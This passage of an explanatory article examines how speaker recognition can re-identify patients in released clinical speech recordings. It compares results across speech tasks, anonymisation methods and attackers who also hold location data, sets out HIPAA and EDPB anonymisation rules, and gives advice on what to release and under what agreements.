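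A data holder can repeat this calculation with its own numbers. For example, a holder might release audio from 1,370 patients, the number of participants in Bridge2AI-Voice, and an attacker might have named recordings of 300 people, one of whom is a patient. The 411,000 comparisons would produce about 0.17 false matches, and the attacker would have a 40% chance of finding the patient. Over many such attacks, about 70% of matches would be correct. If false matches were ten times as common, that share would fall to 19%. The holder should therefore measure the false acceptance rate on its own patients, using known and unknown recordings made on different days.

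### Sentences, syllables and prolonged vowels

Wiepert and colleagues then used 19,195 recordings of 941 Mayo Clinic patients, most of whom had abnormal speech. Each run compared 500 known speakers with 55 unknown ones, again with five speakers in both groups. The known speakers repeated sentences, while the unknown speakers' recordings came from various tasks. The researchers also ran tests in which both groups did the same task. Two of these tests had fewer known speakers, 299 for words and 466 for the reading passage. The table gives the number of false matches per true match.

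| Task in the unknown recordings | Known speakers repeat sentences | Known speakers do the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating sentences | 0.54 | same test |
| Reading a passage | 1.09 | – |
| Repeating words | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| Repeating "puh-tuh-kuh" | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Repeating one syllable, such as "puh" | 8 | 1.17 |
| Holding a vowel ("aaah") | 98.5 | 0.39 |
| All tasks averaged together | 2.56 | – |

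A prolonged vowel has no consonants, no words and little intonation, so it lacks much of what a recogniser learns from sentences. The attacker made almost no true matches between vowels and sentences. But two prolonged vowels are easy to compare because wording and emphasis don't change, so most of the difference between two people's vowels comes from the voice itself.

The recording conditions may also have helped the recogniser. The clinic's recordings vary in medium, microphone distance and background noise, and the paper doesn't report whether a patient's two vowels came from different visits. If they came from the same visit, the recogniser could have matched the room or the tape. Repeating the test with recordings from separate visits would show whether it did.

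Averaging across all of a patient's tasks made the attack less effective than using sentences alone, but this offers little protection because an attacker who can tell vowels from sentences can leave the vowels out.

Matching sentences was also much less reliable than the VoxCeleb results had suggested. Wiepert and colleagues propose several reasons, including the patients' speech disorders, shorter recordings and less training data for PLDA. They don't mention that this experiment used a looser threshold, a likelihood ratio of 99 (both costs 1, π = 0.01) rather than 99,900. The false acceptance rate was around 1 in 10,000, more than 200 times the VoxCeleb rate. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't show how much a speech disorder protects a patient.

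### Later studies of clinical speech

Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) applied the same method in *CANDOR* to recordings they hold. CANDOR combines 61 speech collections, with recordings of 2,057 people it classes as having dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. Four of the collections contain a single person each, and the researchers tested three of these people against about 2,300 speakers. Between 1.7% and 14% of the matches were correct for two of them, and 82% were correct for the third.

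The researchers can't say whether the third person's voice, disorder or microphone made the difference. They attribute the risk mainly to the length of the candidate list. They also point out that anyone with the clinic's patient list could identify a lone participant from the country, condition, clinic and date of an agreement, so they left such details out of the paper and gave only the language and the broad type of disorder. Judging by the 82% figure, a long list of candidates doesn't protect everyone.

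A speech disorder doesn't reliably hide a speaker's identity. Muller and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,800 people with speech disorders in which the average EER was 0.89%, and people with dysarthria were about as recognisable as healthy speakers. *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (2026) found slightly higher EERs for people with Parkinson's disease in most of its tests. This may be because its recogniser wasn't trained on disordered speech, so an attacker who trained one on patients' recordings could do better.

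Anonymising the voice is another option, but it can remove the signs of disease. Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on 14 diagnostic tasks in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*. Replacing recordings with a synthetic voice reading the transcript reduced the diagnosis of voice disorders almost to chance. The two methods that shifted the formants did less damage, but one of them gave the weakest privacy of the five. Anonymisation generally did less harm to tests for depression and dementia, perhaps because they rely more on words and pauses.

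The researchers' own system, CASA, uses a language model to choose and adjust a method for each task. Its targets are an EER of at least 20% and a loss of less than three percentage points in diagnostic accuracy. CASA met them on all 14 tasks, while the best single method did so on eight. Because CASA adjusts the method until its own scores are good enough, results from the separate attackers are better evidence of privacy. The attacker retrained on anonymised speech had an average EER of 33.8%, which is a substantial improvement on unaltered speech but doesn't show that any particular patient is safe.

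### When the attacker also knows where people live

Metadata can undo some of the protection that anonymisation gives. In *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, which used fictional addresses, the risk rose steadily as the location became more precise. The table shows how often a semi-informed attacker with one anonymised recording of each person singled somebody out, correctly or not.

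| Known besides the voice | Average candidates left | Singled out | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,800 | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Large census area | 2,583 | 41.9% | 36.8% |
| Medium census area | 540 | 49.3% | 36.8% |
| Smallest census area | 123 | 58.5% | 37.0% |
| Smallest area, and lives alone | 24 | 71.8% | 37.8% |

A release that includes postcodes could pass a test that uses only the voice, even though postcodes can make speakers easier to identify. Location added most when recordings were short. With 30 recordings per person and 3,200 candidates, the voice alone singled people out 95% of the time, so location could add little.

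The researchers assigned addresses without regard to how people sounded, but in a real release an accent might confirm a location and make the attack easier. Removing location from the files may not be enough, since an attacker can try to infer personal attributes from speech. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, profiles inferred from anonymised speech sometimes worked as well for re-identification as profiles from the original speech.

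### How US and European law treat a voice

The main US rules for patient data, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), provide two ways to de-identify it. Under one of them, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including "finger and voice prints", and must not know of any way to identify people from what remains. The list doesn't mention ordinary recordings, but anyone can compute a speaker embedding from one, so relying on Safe Harbor for unaltered speech is risky.

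The other route is expert determination, in which a qualified expert must find, and document the analysis showing, that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could use the recordings, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify someone. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk, and neither an EER nor a ratio of false to true matches is enough by itself to meet the standard.

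HHS suggests that experts consider whether a feature stays the same over time, whether it appears elsewhere with a name attached, and how well it distinguishes people. A voice is highly stable and distinctive, though a progressive disease can change it. Patients differ most in whether their voice appears elsewhere with their name. A retired teacher with no recordings online is much harder to name than a local politician, even if a recogniser separates both voices equally well.

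Under European law, recordings are personal data if a speaker can be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July 2026. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it. The same recordings can be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for an independent research institute. But if the institute is likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the patients, they are personal data for the institute too.

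The risk has to be insignificant in practice, but not zero. The EDPB also looks at how precise and reliable an attack's results are, so the fall in reliability that Wiepert and colleagues found is relevant. But the draft requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, and an average can't show that. Removing the most exposed patients wouldn't solve this, since Dufour and colleagues found that the patients most exposed to one attack are mostly not those most exposed to another.

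Wiepert and colleagues argue that most recipients would have no reason to identify anyone. This is probably true and lowers the real risk, but the EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It does let the holder weigh the value of an identification against the cost and effort of making one. A holder can therefore argue that an attack would be expensive and bring little benefit, but cannot rely only on the claim that nobody would want to try.

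### What to release, to whom and on what terms

Anyone releasing recordings should start with the least revealing speech that still supports the research. Prolonged vowels are safer than sentences if the attacker has only ordinary speech to compare them with. Wiepert and colleagues recommend sharing vowels only while no comparable public dataset exists, but Muller and colleagues note that researchers can already obtain VOC-ALS, a collection of vowels and repeated syllables from 153 people. An attacker could use it to train a model that recognises speakers from their vowels, but to identify a patient they would still need a named recording of that patient's prolonged vowel.

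Free conversation needs more work, because patients may say their names or addresses. Cui and colleagues used a language model to find such details in calls to a crisis hotline. The model scored 0.861 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed details and false alarms, so a person should still check its output. Recordings may also contain the voices of relatives or clinicians who may not have agreed to the release.

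The metadata can be limited to what researchers need, which may include a diagnosis and an age group but not a town or an exact date. Giving each recording its own pseudonym makes it harder to pool one person's recordings, though a speaker recogniser can still regroup many unaltered recordings. If the research doesn't follow patients over time, releasing fewer recordings of each is also worthwhile.

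Public release carries the most risk, since the holder can't choose the recipients or recall the files. Wiepert and colleagues warn that companies could build voice search engines like those that already exist for faces. A public medical recording could then turn up in a search by someone who had never heard of the dataset. Most holders of clinical speech already restrict access. In CANDOR, signed agreements or research-only conditions cover 82% of the people with dysarthria, and open licences cover 10%. In the interview study *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, one company said it couldn't change patients' voices because the recordings would no longer be useful.

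The agreement with recipients should forbid them to identify speakers, match the files against other recordings or pass them on, and require them to report any accidental identification. These terms matter under HIPAA because its Privacy Rule does not restrict de-identified data. Under the EDPB's draft, a contract can only supplement technical protection. One technical protection is to let researchers analyse the recordings on the hospital's own computers, with limited and monitored access, so that they never have a copy to match against other recordings.

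The holder also needs to check what patients agreed to. One collection in CANDOR has an open licence, but its consent form allows only the training of speech recognisers. The holder needs to decide separately whether to release trained models. Muller and colleagues plan to release general models but not versions adapted to any of the lone participants. Before releasing a model, they require a test of whether it can reproduce its training recordings.

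Some experts put a time limit on a HIPAA determination, and the EDPB recommends repeating the assessment periodically. For speech, this means rerunning the attack with a current recogniser and searching again for named recordings of the patients. If the result is worse, the hospital can stop new downloads, but it can demand the deletion of existing copies only if the agreement allows it.
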